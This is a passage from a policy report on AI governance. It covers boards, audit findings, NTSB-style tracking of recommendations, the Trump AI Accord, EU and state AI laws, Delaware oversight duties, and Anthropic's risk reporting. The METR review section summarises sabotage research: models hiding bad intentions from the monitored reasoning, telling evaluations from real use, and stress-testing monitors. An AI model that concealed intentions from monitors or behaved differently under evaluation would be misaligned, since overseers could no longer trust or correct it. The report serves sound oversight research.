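| Chief audit executive's opinion | Disagrees. Until 29 May nobody read misuse alerts at weekends, so the company could have missed an incident. The published safety framework promises these tests. Nobody knows whether the model is dangerous. |

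The page includes management's reasons as well as the auditors' reply, because directors may find the reasons convincing. It also includes a deadline for a decision. A board that meets about seven times a year and last met on 15 September would next meet in early November, two weeks after the new model went on sale, so the committee has to hold a special meeting.

### What the directors can decide

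The directors can order both repairs and accept the delay. They can also consider each repair separately, which management did not do. The block would protect every future release, and the lack of known incidents is not a reason to reject it. The case for testing the old version is weaker if the company is about to withdraw it. The committee might let management skip those tests if the old model leaves the market on 20 October and the new one has a full set of results. But according to the register, former contractors could still copy the model's weights until late April, and withdrawing the model would not remove a stolen copy.

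If the directors want more evidence first, they can ask an outside assessor to run a short set of hacking tests within a week, or restrict the model until the full results are in. They can also accept the risk themselves, in which case the minutes should record their reasons, the safeguards and an expiry date. Directors who believe the tests are unnecessary should change the published framework, because otherwise the company would keep promising tests that its board had decided not to run.

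The worst outcome is for the committee merely to "note" the page, because the chief executive's acceptance would then stand without any director's agreement.

### Refusals on the public record

Outsiders would normally never see such a notice, but they can see refusals in American transport safety. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes to regulators, manufacturers and others, but it cannot order them to act. It has issued more than 15,800 recommendations since 1967, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*. A section of the U.S. Code, *Secretary of Transportation's responses to safety recommendations*, requires the Secretary to reply in writing within 90 days and state whether the department will adopt all or part of a recommendation or refuse it.

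The NTSB then gives each recommendation one of the public labels defined in its *Status Explanation*. The right-hand column below applies some of these labels to the invented company.

| Label | Meaning | When it would fit the missing tests |
|---|---|---|
| Open, acceptable response | The recipient plans a repair that would comply | In March, when management agreed to the repair |
| Open, unacceptable response | The recipient disagrees or is too slow, and there is reason to press it again | Now |
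| Closed, acceptable alternate action | A different repair achieved the same aim | If engineers built another release control that worked as well |
| Closed, reconsidered | The recipient refused and gave convincing reasons | If management proved that the January tests had covered the released version after all |
| Closed, unacceptable action | The recipient refused, and more discussion would not change its mind | If the board accepted the risk over the auditors' objection |
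| Closed, no longer applicable | Events have removed the reason for the recommendation | If the company stopped releasing models altogether |

These labels distinguish refusals that convinced the investigators from refusals they gave up arguing about. A company that marked both as "closed" would lose that information. The recipient cannot choose its own label.

The NTSB issued 131 recommendations in 2025. In the same year it closed 67 recommendations as acceptable and 9 as unacceptable, so 88% of these closures were favourable. This percentage doesn't measure how many recommendations recipients adopt, because it leaves out those still open, and closing one usually takes several years. The agency also counts a closure once for each recipient, but a new recommendation only once, however many recipients it has.

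Publicity does not guarantee action. After a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) issued 50 recommendations. Six months later its chair, Jennifer Homendy, complained that the country was "no closer today" to addressing many of the safety gaps, according to WTOP's *NTSB chair pleads for urgency from Congress* (2026). *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026) describes a journalism centre's finding that the federal rail regulator had acted on only five of 81 recommendations. Still, the public can hold a regulator to account for inaction only if someone records how it responds to recommendations.

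Meta has a similar arrangement with its Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews the company's decisions to remove or keep content on its social networks. The board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, while its wider recommendations only require a public answer. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026) wrote that the board had made more than 300 recommendations and that Meta had adopted roughly 75% of them "either whole or in part". Both are members of the board, which did the counting, and the figure does not separate full adoption from partial. They want AI companies to set up similar independent bodies and to answer both their rulings and their advice publicly.

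### OpenAI's answers on gpt-oss

OpenAI has published a partial list of this kind for gpt-oss-120b, a model it released in August 2025 with weights anyone can download. METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the safety expert Daniel Kang had reviewed the company's method for retraining the model to be dangerous. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), they made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers had marked highly urgent. For example, it added training data on faulty laboratory procedures, updated an old virology test and separated questions the model refused to answer from those it got wrong.

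OpenAI gave reasons for declining the other three urgent recommendations:

- Reviewers wanted all the tests to let the model try several times and keep its best answer. OpenAI had partly done this elsewhere and expected little from a full rerun.
- They suggested calculating a combined score using closed models, which would count refusals as zero and substitute answers that were not refusals. OpenAI replied that its closed models had generally answered the harmless stand-in tasks anyway, so the score would give little idea of how well an open model could fill the gaps that closed models leave on truly malicious tasks.
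- They proposed dropping ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can correct mistakes in laboratory procedures, from the criteria for a dangerous model. OpenAI kept it because it provided a warning that no other test did.

The last refusal seems sound because, although ProtocolQA was imperfect, OpenAI would have known less about its model without it. The other eight declined recommendations were less urgent, and the card contains no reasons for declining them, though OpenAI explained its refusals privately to METR, according to METR (2025).

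METR wrote 17 of the 22 recommendations. It understood from OpenAI that the company had adopted nine of them, but METR's own breakdown adds up to eight. One urgent recommendation may explain the difference. METR had asked for clear criteria for deciding when a model reaches "High" capability, a danger level in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI listed this recommendation as implemented and wrote that it had clarified the criteria. METR judged the request only partly met, because OpenAI described its decisions as "a holistic process" without stating what results would count as High. When METR raised this again, OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biological and chemical risks, but it did not share the thresholds or its reasoning for them. In effect, OpenAI had closed a recommendation that METR considered open, which is a good reason to let the reviewer decide when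 a recommendation has been met.

OpenAI had also limited the reviewers to recommendations about testing for catastrophic risks that the company could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model. A proposal to delay the release for three months of further tests would therefore have been out of scope and could not have appeared among the 11 refusals.

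OpenAI reviewed METR's account before publication and asked METR to remove a reference to an unpublished draft. The reference was part of METR's discussion of how OpenAI followed up on the request for clear criteria. METR removed it and kept its conclusions.

### What became of METR's advice to Anthropic

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, so its reviews show which concerns came back. The first report, in 2025, covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. After Anthropic revised its report, the final review listed 3 significant issues and 9 minor ones, some of them new.

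Anthropic first stated that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. This matters because a model under such pressure can learn to keep bad intentions out of the text that people monitor. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

METR's recommendations had varied results, judging by its own later reviews:

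| Recommendation in October 2025 | What followed |
|---|---|
| Summarise publicly the evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model | Anthropic added some details and kept its estimates private, which the reviewers thought appropriate |
| Avoid unnecessary training pressure on the model's reasoning | Anthropic suggested steps for future models, which the reviewers found promising |
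| Develop ways to put an upper limit on what models can do in very long tasks | The reviewers asked again in March 2026 |
| Test whether the model can tell an evaluation from real use | The reviewers asked for a similar investigation in March 2026 |
| Check how well monitoring catches known bad behaviour | In March 2026 the reviewers recommended deliberate attacks on the monitoring, and wider coverage |
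| Predict a model's abilities in advance | In March 2026 the reviewers still found few testable predictions |
| Explore removing discussions of scheming from the training data | The recommendations of March 2026 do not mention it |

The request for an upper limit on abilities has the longest history. When Anthropic reported on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, its main evidence for such a limit was a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) asked for more rigorous evidence and said that suitable tests were still feasible.

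METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's employee survey more closely. The survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 1% had to choose the same answer as one who thought it was 49%. Five employees at first gave higher answers. After following up with them, Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct that statement. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report.

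In an audit register, this would be a single finding, open since October 2025. Anthropic had only three and a half months between METR's first review and the February reports, and tests of work that takes people hundreds of hours are hard to build. It dealt with other criticisms much faster. Six days after receiving a draft of the Opus 4.6 review, it sent back a revised report, and METR withdrew two significant issues and six minor ones. Those issues mostly concerned how Anthropic argued its case in the report, which it could improve by rewriting. The recurring requests were mostly for new experiments. A simple adoption rate would count both kinds of change equally, even though a new test takes much more work than a clearer paragraph.

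Progress can also be lost between reports. The 2025 report stated explicitly that its conclusion depended on the assumption that no other major AI developer was using Claude at scale, possibly with weaker safeguards. The February 2026 report omitted this assumption. METR called the omission a significant issue, and the March revision did not resolve it.

METR's 2026 reviews do not give the status of each earlier recommendation, so readers have to compare the documents themselves. Even then, they cannot tell whether Anthropic adopted the idea of filtering the training data, refused it or answered in private. A private answer is possible because the company replied to more than two dozen of METR's questions in correspondence. A status label and one sentence of explanation would be enough to make the outcome clear.

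### Would such lists do more harm than good?

Listing refusals could become a formality. Managers would learn which phrases the auditors accept, and "limited expected benefit" can excuse almost anything. The best protection is to require reasons that someone can check. For example, the vice-president's claim of no known incidents looked much weaker once the auditors compared it with the months of unread weekend alerts. Checking takes time, so a company should probably require full notices only for findings rated critical or high.

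Legal caution is harder to overcome. A signed page stating that the chief executive knew a model was untested and chose not to test it could help anyone who later sued the company or its directors. Lawyers may therefore advise executives to reply vaguely or only in conversation. The IIA accepts that a company's procedure may require auditors to consult the company's lawyers. But avoiding a written record does not reduce the risk, and it leaves conscientious directors unable to show that they asked the right questions.

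Companies can also publish a shorter version of what they write down, such as the label and a short reason, without technical details that would help an attacker or a competitor. An outsider with access to the full text can check what the company left out. METR did this for Anthropic's 2025 report and found the redactions justified on balance.

Auditors may also ask for less if they know that managers' refusals will be counted. A company could then boast that its managers adopt 95% of recommendations, when the auditors had only learned what managers would accept. The NTSB's 50 recommendations after the Washington collision suggest that public tracking does not always have this effect, but internal auditors, unlike the NTSB, work for the organisation they advise. Directors should therefore never judge auditors by their adoption rate. They can also use their private meetings with the chief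 audit executive to ask which recommendations the auditors considered but dropped.

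## What do the law and the companies' own promises require of boards?

The IIA's Standards bind auditors, so a court would not enforce them against a board that reads an audit report and ignores it. Directors' duties come instead from the promises six companies made in the Accord, the AI laws of the European Union and several American states, and the long-standing rules for all directors in Delaware, where most of the leading developers are incorporated. Together these require directors to find out about serious safety problems and respond in good faith, but they seldom require a company to make a particular repair.

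### The Accord's four layers

Six executives signed the Accord with President Trump: Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Trump published it on his social network, Truth Social, Infosecurity Magazine reported. Several other executives, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

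The commitments fit on one page and describe four layers. The right-hand column below applies them to the invented company that released an untested model.

| Layer | What the Accord calls for | At the invented company |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend), and keep them from hacking | The missing tests, and a release system that blocks untested versions |
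| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that problems get fixed | The auditors who noticed that the version numbers did not match |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | An assessor who tries to release an untested version |
| Board committee | Receive reports from everyone above and ensure that problems get fixed | The directors who received the notice of 22 September |

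The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the accord's text. The signatories call the outside auditor and the board committee "independent", but not the internal team, which each company only has to "empower". A company could give that job to a safety team that reports to the head of research, which the IIA would not accept as internal audit.

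The fourth layer is more demanding. The committee should hear from the teams that run the controls and from both sets of auditors, so that the chief executive is not its only source. It should also ensure that "any issues identified are remediated". Read literally, this forbids the board to accept any risk, even one as minor as an outdated checklist. No committee could work that way, so directors will have to decide which problems matter most. The Accord gives them no severity grades, deadlines or procedure for handling refused recommendations.

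The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* lists other gaps: the signatories did not agree on qualifications for auditors, standards of independence, publication of the reports, penalties, or what the committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem. In Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, the AI governance expert Luiza Jarovsky says that nobody defined "alignment" or "robust internal controls" or proposed a way to measure them.

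Connor Martin, who used to negotiate binding national security agreements with companies at the US Treasury, doubts that the signatories promised much. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, he points out that they only "believe" each company "should" build the four layers. He writes that government lawyers would strike both words from a binding agreement because nobody can show that a company has broken a commitment worded that way. The signatories used "will" only when they agreed to meet regularly and set standards. Martin is right about those words, but near the end the signatories also declare that their companies "are committed to doing this" whether or not anyone requires it. That is a promise, but it has no deadline, so a company that still has no committee in 2028 could claim to be committed to appointing one.

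The law required the agreements Martin negotiated to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. Outsiders could verify that a company had named a committee, but without published reports they could not tell whether the committee had made anyone fix a problem.

The regular meetings could fill some of these gaps. For example, the companies might agree that releasing a model without a promised test is always a critical finding, so that none of them could choose a milder scale. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a former Google policy lead, expects working out the details to take "the next months and years", according to WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026). The meetings also carry an antitrust risk. Plaintiffs have already filed suits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development, according to Crowell & Moring's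 *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's rules come much closer to ordinary internal audit. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers can manage "systemic" risks, which are large-scale harms from the most capable models. Under Commitment 8, companies must decide who is responsible for these risks at every level, from operational teams to the board.

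artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* summarises the commitment as a duty to assign oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance. The Code also describes an arrangement that regulators will presume to be good enough:

- A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, oversees how the company manages the risks.
- Executives who run research or products own the risks that their work creates.
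- A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them, and may not also run research or products.
- Someone such as a chief audit executive, with an internal audit team or its equivalent, gives the board assurance that the whole system is adequate.

This is the three lines model with different names. At the invented company, the vice-president for research would own the risk of a dangerous release, and the chief executive could not also put her in charge of monitoring it.

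Commitment 8 also requires companies to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Even formally independent auditors cannot repeat a test without time on the company's chips. Companies must also promote a healthy risk culture, and the Code suggests signs of one, such as staff saying in anonymous surveys that they feel able to raise concerns.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how an imaginary developer might turn all this into a policy, with separate sections on responsibilities, resources and culture. But the Code, like the Accord, has no severity grades or deadlines for audit findings, so a board could receive strong evidence that a control doesn't work and still take a year to discuss it.

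Signing the Code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act, which it supports, is binding. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Following the Code is the simplest way for developers to show that they comply. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. Meta must still obey the Act, but it can try to satisfy regulators without an internal audit team or a board committee.

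### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, its internal governance practices for carrying out the framework. Legislators did not specify those practices, so a company could describe either an audit team that reports to the board or a weekly meeting of product managers.

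But SB 53 also requires these companies to comply with the frameworks they publish. If the invented company were large enough to qualify, its missing tests would break the law as well as a promise. Its board could still drop the promise by changing the framework, but the company would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. OpenAI was reported to be seeking at least $30 billion from investors, 30,000 times as much (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A fine that small would rarely give a company reason to delay a model by three weeks.

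SB 53 gives directors one source of information that managers do not control. Large developers must let employees who work on safety risks report serious dangers anonymously. At least once a quarter, they must share those reports and the company's responses with officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses of wrongdoing. No similar rule covers audit findings. If an employee complained anonymously about the missing tests, the invented company would have to tell its directors within about three months, but it would not have to tell them about the auditors' critical finding on the same tests.

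New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. Large developers will have to publish and follow a framework that covers internal governance, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither state requires an internal audit team, a board safety committee or a regular outside audit.

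Other legislators are moving towards compulsory audits. Crowell & Moring notes that Illinois now requires safety audits and that California has passed laws creating a process to validate AI auditors. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which has provisions on internal risk management, corporate governance and independent evaluation.

### Delaware's duty of oversight

Delaware's courts developed directors' duty of oversight long before anyone legislated on AI. It is called the Caremark duty, after a 1996 case about Caremark International, a health-care company that had paid about $250 million after an investigation into illegal payments to doctors. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent this. Chancellor William Allen approved a modest settlement, but he wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system for learning whether the company is obeying the law.

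Delaware's Supreme Court confirmed the duty in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors can breach it by making no real attempt to set up a reporting system, or by having one and knowingly ignoring its reports. The court classed both as disloyalty. A Delaware company may excuse its directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty, so directors who breach this duty can be personally liable.

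For two decades, shareholders rarely got far with claims that directors had failed to oversee their company. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let one proceed against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, whose ice cream had spread listeria and killed three people. Managers had received several reports of contamination. According to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject and no rule that managers must report on it, and its minutes contained no sign that the directors had heard about the problem. Blue Bell replied that it had followed food regulations and that managers had discussed operations with the board in general terms. The court considered this insufficient because food safety was "mission critical" to a company that made only ice cream.

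In 2021 a Delaware judge, Morgan Zurn, applied the same reasoning to Boeing. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft had crashed within five months, killing 346 people. No board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and managers told the directors about it only when they chose to. Zurn also found that shareholders had adequately alleged that the board treated the first crash as a public relations problem rather than a warning. She let the claims against the directors proceed.

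At this stage a court assumes that the shareholders' account is true and decides only whether the conduct they describe would amount to bad faith. Both cases settled before a verdict, Blue Bell's for $60 million and Boeing's for $237.5 million. Insurers pay most or all of the money in such settlements.

Safety is plausibly as central to Anthropic and OpenAI as food safety was to Blue Bell. Anthropic would have trouble denying this because, as Basu reported, it warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its leaked prospectus for selling shares to the public. The argument is weaker for Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta because they earn most of their money from advertising.

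### A graded finding as evidence

Shareholders can ask a Delaware company for its records before they sue. Since March 2025 the law has mostly limited them to formal documents, such as board minutes and papers that directors received. Shareholders of the invented company normally couldn't obtain the auditors' register while only the auditors had it. The notice of 22 September went to a board committee, so they could probably obtain that.

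Suppose the committee merely notes the page, and a criminal then uses the untested model to shut down a hospital. The shareholders' lawyers would have a document showing that the directors knew of a critical finding, knew that their own auditors disagreed with the chief executive, and had a deadline for deciding. Failing to act could come close to knowingly ignoring a warning. According to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*, a red flag counts only if the need to respond is so obvious that directors who do nothing must be knowingly neglecting their duty. An overdue finding with the company's highest grade would be strong evidence of that need.

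The earlier cases suggest that directors are no safer without such notices. Blue Bell's minutes harmed its directors because they contained nothing about food safety. In August 2026 Zurn, by then a justice of the state's Supreme Court, dismissed a second suit against Boeing's directors and officers, over a panel that blew out of a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024. Workers had removed the panel's bolts for a repair and never put them back. The shareholders had filled 95 pages of their complaint with routine reports to the board, which they presented as ignored warnings. Zurn saw the reports as evidence that the directors had been doing their job. The board had also agreed to slow production to improve quality. Zurn warned against turning thorough reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty".

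Directors therefore face the most legal risk when they know about a serious problem and have no record of a response. In January 2026 the Delaware court allowed claims to proceed against directors and officers of the property company eXp World Holdings, who had allegedly failed to act on reports of sexual assault. According to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support*, "nominal or superficial actions" may not be enough. At the invented company, reminding the testers might count as superficial when the auditors had asked the company to block untested releases.

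Directors don't have to respond by ordering the repair that the auditors wanted. Mondaq's *Corporate Governance Field Guide* advises directors who decide against further action to record their reasons and how far they looked into the matter. If the committee questions the vice-president, commissions a week of outside hacking tests and then accepts the risk until 20 October, a court would probably respect its decision even if the hospital attack followed. The duty of oversight gives directors a strong reason to read and discuss the auditors' page, but a much weaker one to delay the next model.

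### Why these suits rarely succeed

Judges quoted by Mondaq have called an oversight claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win. Shareholders must show that directors acted in bad faith, and a foolish decision made after an honest discussion is not bad faith. Shareholders must also set out detailed facts before they can question witnesses or demand internal emails. Because the claim belongs to the company, they normally have to show that the board could not fairly decide whether to sue. Any damages go to the company, so the hospital and its patients would receive nothing from such a suit.

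The largest obstacle for AI safety may be that courts treat breaking the law differently from taking a business risk. In 2020 hackers used SolarWinds' software to enter the networks of the company's customers. Shareholders alleged that the company's full board had not discussed cybersecurity for about two years. A Delaware judge dismissed their suit in 2022, partly because the directors had not let the company break any law. An AI developer that skips a test no law requires might benefit from the same reasoning.

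SB 53 could change this for the largest developers, because it makes following their own frameworks a legal duty. Zurn's 2026 ruling made the same distinction, letting directors judge business risks but not disobey clear legal obligations. If the invented company came under SB 53, its directors could not accept the risk of releasing more untested models while the framework still promised the tests. They would have to order the tests or openly change the framework. The risk of personal liability could then matter more to directors than California's $1 million fine. No court has tested this argument, and a vague framework would weaken it, because a company cannot clearly break a promise to use "appropriate" safeguards.

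In Law360's *Operational AI Washing*, Akerman lawyers noted that no final Delaware decision had applied the duty to failures in AI governance. Tian (2026), in *Nvidia board's idolatry of Jensen Huang*, argued that Nvidia's directors could be sued for breaching it because they defer too much to their chief executive. Delaware's rulings do not bind the directors of Musk's xAI. The company was incorporated in Nevada and now belongs to SpaceX, which moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024.

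### What public benefit status changes

Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose charters name a public purpose. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company can spend money on safety if they can connect it to shareholders' long-term interests, which is rarely hard. Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests against the stated purpose and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. If the invented company were a public benefit corporation, its board could order a three-week delay for the public's sake even if it expected the delay to lose shareholders money.

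The board could also decide the other way, and Delaware law would protect that choice if the directors were informed, had no personal stake and reached a decision that some person of sound judgement might approve. Members of the public cannot sue over how the board strikes the balance, but shareholders can. In an unlisted company, those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares. At the valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion that Basu reported for OpenAI, 2% would be worth about $28 billion. The company must report to shareholders on its public purpose every two years, but Delaware does not require an outside check of the report. Companies can give up benefit corporation status, as xAI did in 2024 under Nevada's version of the law.

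OpenAI is under a stricter rule. When it reorganised in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained a commitment that its directors would consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, in decisions about safety and security. The vice-president's complaint about a delayed launch would carry less weight with such a board. She could still argue that the mission itself requires speed, because a less careful rival might otherwise reach the market first, and directors could sincerely agree.

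### Does the Accord have legal teeth?

Trump called the Accord "morally binding". In October 2026 Scott Kupor, who directs the federal personnel office, argued that the outside auditors' reports also give the Accord "real legal teeth". Kupor is one of four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created that month to coordinate federal AI policy.

An outside report could matter in court. Suppose an assessor tells the invented company that its release system accepts untested versions, and the company then announces that independent auditors have confirmed its controls. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, could use the report to show that the announcement was false. Mehta told WBOI that this was the main way he knew of to enforce such promises. But the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It often begins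 with an order, and the company faces penalties if it later violates that order. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is another leader of the Super Intelligence Force, whose task includes keeping America ahead in AI, according to Crowell & Moring. He may therefore hesitate to bring a case that slows down an American developer.

Investors could have a stronger claim if a company misled them. In 2018 Google found a flaw that had exposed users' private data, and an internal memo warned its leaders about the consequences of disclosing it. Alphabet then told investors that its risks had not materially changed. A federal appeals court let the investors' suit proceed in 2021, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. Investors could likewise use an outside auditor's report on an unsafe model to show that a company's leaders knew of the risk, especially if the company is listed or about to be.

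In these examples the penalty comes from existing laws, and the report only makes a breach easier to prove. Kupor's claim also assumes that a critical report exists and that someone outside the company can obtain it. Under the Accord, the company chooses the assessor, agrees on what to examine and may keep the result secret. It could ask its lawyers to commission the work and then try to withhold the report as confidential legal advice. A company that hires no assessor faces no penalty under the Accord and may avoid creating evidence against itself.

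Trump's description of the promise to hire an auditor is therefore more accurate than Kupor's, though Kupor is partly right about what can follow once a company has kept that promise. Compulsory audits, like those in Illinois, would remove the advantage a company gains by never asking for an audit.

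## What do the boards of leading AI developers see?

The six companies that signed the Accord differ widely in how much they publish about what their directors hear of safety problems. Anthropic and OpenAI have described their arrangements in some detail, but much less is known about those at Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Useful questions about each company are which directors oversee safety, what reaches them and when, whether they can stop a release, and who can remove them. The last question matters because directors who could lose their seats for delaying a product may hesitate to delay it.

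### Anthropic's risk reports

Every three to six months Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, which covers what its models can do, how they might contribute to a catastrophe, what safeguards it has, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, sets out how a report reaches the directors:

1. Anthropic's experts assess the risks and draft the report.
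2. The company collects internal criticism of the draft, looking for weak methods, gaps and missing evidence. It usually asks trusted outsiders as well.
3. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, receive the report and the criticism. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with any development or release that depends on it.
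4. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with the power to elect most of the directors.

Directors therefore normally learn of a decision after the executives have made it. They can still object, and a board can overrule its chief executive, but the policy does not require executives to wait for the directors before acting.

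The internal criticism may be the most useful material directors receive, because they can read what Anthropic's own specialists thought was wrong with the report instead of relying on Amodei to tell them. At least 200 employees must also receive the full report, so someone who knows the models well may notice if it is misleading. But the executives do not have to answer the criticism, so a director who received thirty comments with a long report would have to work out which were serious and which the executives had rejected.

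The procedure changes when Anthropic relies heavily on marginal risk analysis, the argument that its own release would add little to the danger given what competitors already offer. For example, a new model might help criminals attack computer networks, but a competitor might already sell one that is nearly as good at it. If this argument plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report.

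It is sensible to reserve this case for people who do not run the business, since a company could use its rivals' recklessness to justify almost any release. The phrase "a major role" is the weak point, because the policy does not say who decides whether the comparison played one. The Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for interpreting the policy in general, so the officer, who also has to approve the report, could decide whether the directors' approval is necessary.

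Timing is another limitation, because Anthropic does not produce a Risk Report for each new model. At the industry's pace of about one major release every 110 days, directors could receive two reports in a year with three releases. When Anthropic releases a model that is significantly more capable than its predecessors, it must publish a separate analysis of the model's risks, but the policy does not require anyone to send that analysis to the board beforehand.

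Anthropic's directors could have a report for five weeks before outside reviewers comment on it. When the company commissions a full outside review, it sends the reviewers the report within a week of sending it to the board and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Anthropic is working towards having the outside review finished first, and may later require this.

### What Anthropic's board hears between reports

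Anthropic's employees can anonymously report suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company must update the board on these reports every quarter, whether or not it found them justified. If it confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly. Employees can complain to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not report to the officer. For complaints about the officer, at least one recipient must be a director.

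These rules work well for problems that an employee notices and is willing to report but, like SB 53, they do not cover audit findings. Anthropic also promises regular internal reviews of how it carries out the policy, and a review by an outside organisation about once a year. The policy does not require it to send the results of either to the board.

The Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out Anthropic's goals for improving its safeguards, is the nearest thing to a list of overdue repairs. The board and the Trust receive it, and each Risk Report must discuss any goals that the company changed or missed. Anthropic keeps old versions online, so a director can compare a goal's current date with its original one. But the Roadmap lists improvements that Anthropic chose to aim for, so a fault that an auditor found would not appear there unless someone added it.

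Risk Reports must also describe "noteworthy" cases in which Anthropic departed from the safeguards described in the previous report. Missing tests might qualify, but the report's drafters have to judge what is noteworthy, and the policy gives them no severity grades for doing so.

Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to a Reuters story on KSL about the company's October 2026 share prospectus. The membership appears unchanged since then. Under the policy, Risk Reports go to the whole board. It is unclear whether the committee sees anything earlier or can hold up a release.

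Narasimhan's experience may help, because drug companies have to test their products for years before selling them. But neither he nor Liddell made his career in AI research, and Narasimhan has another large company to run. They would depend on others to tell them which weaknesses in a long report were serious. Severity grades exist partly to help such readers.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic set up the Trust to balance the public's interests with those of its shareholders. Anthropic says the Trust has five trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and that its rules are meant to keep them free of any financial interest in the company. The Trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which pays nothing but lets it elect and remove directors. According to Anthropic, Narasimhan's appointment gave directors chosen by the Trust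 a majority on the seven-member board.

The Trust has changed more than the committee has. Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair, joined in July 2026, when the other trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, Richard Fontaine and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, according to NDTV Profit's *Former Fed Chairman Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust*. The physicist Christopher Stubbs followed on 21 October, as CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reported. Shah, who chairs the Trust, has a background in global health, and Fontaine has one in national security. In his newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the Trust still looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

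The trustees are at least well informed. They receive each Risk Report when the board does and get regular briefings on training, tests and safeguards. Since April 2026 they have been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs their approval for its choice of outside reviewers. An unnamed source told the reporter Cory Weinberg that trustees often attend board meetings.

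Their power to act on this information is more limited. They can withhold approval when Anthropic's case depends heavily on its rivals' risks, but the policy gives them no general veto over releases. They also can't dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. To remove him, they would have to persuade the directors they elected, or replace those directors with others who would do it.

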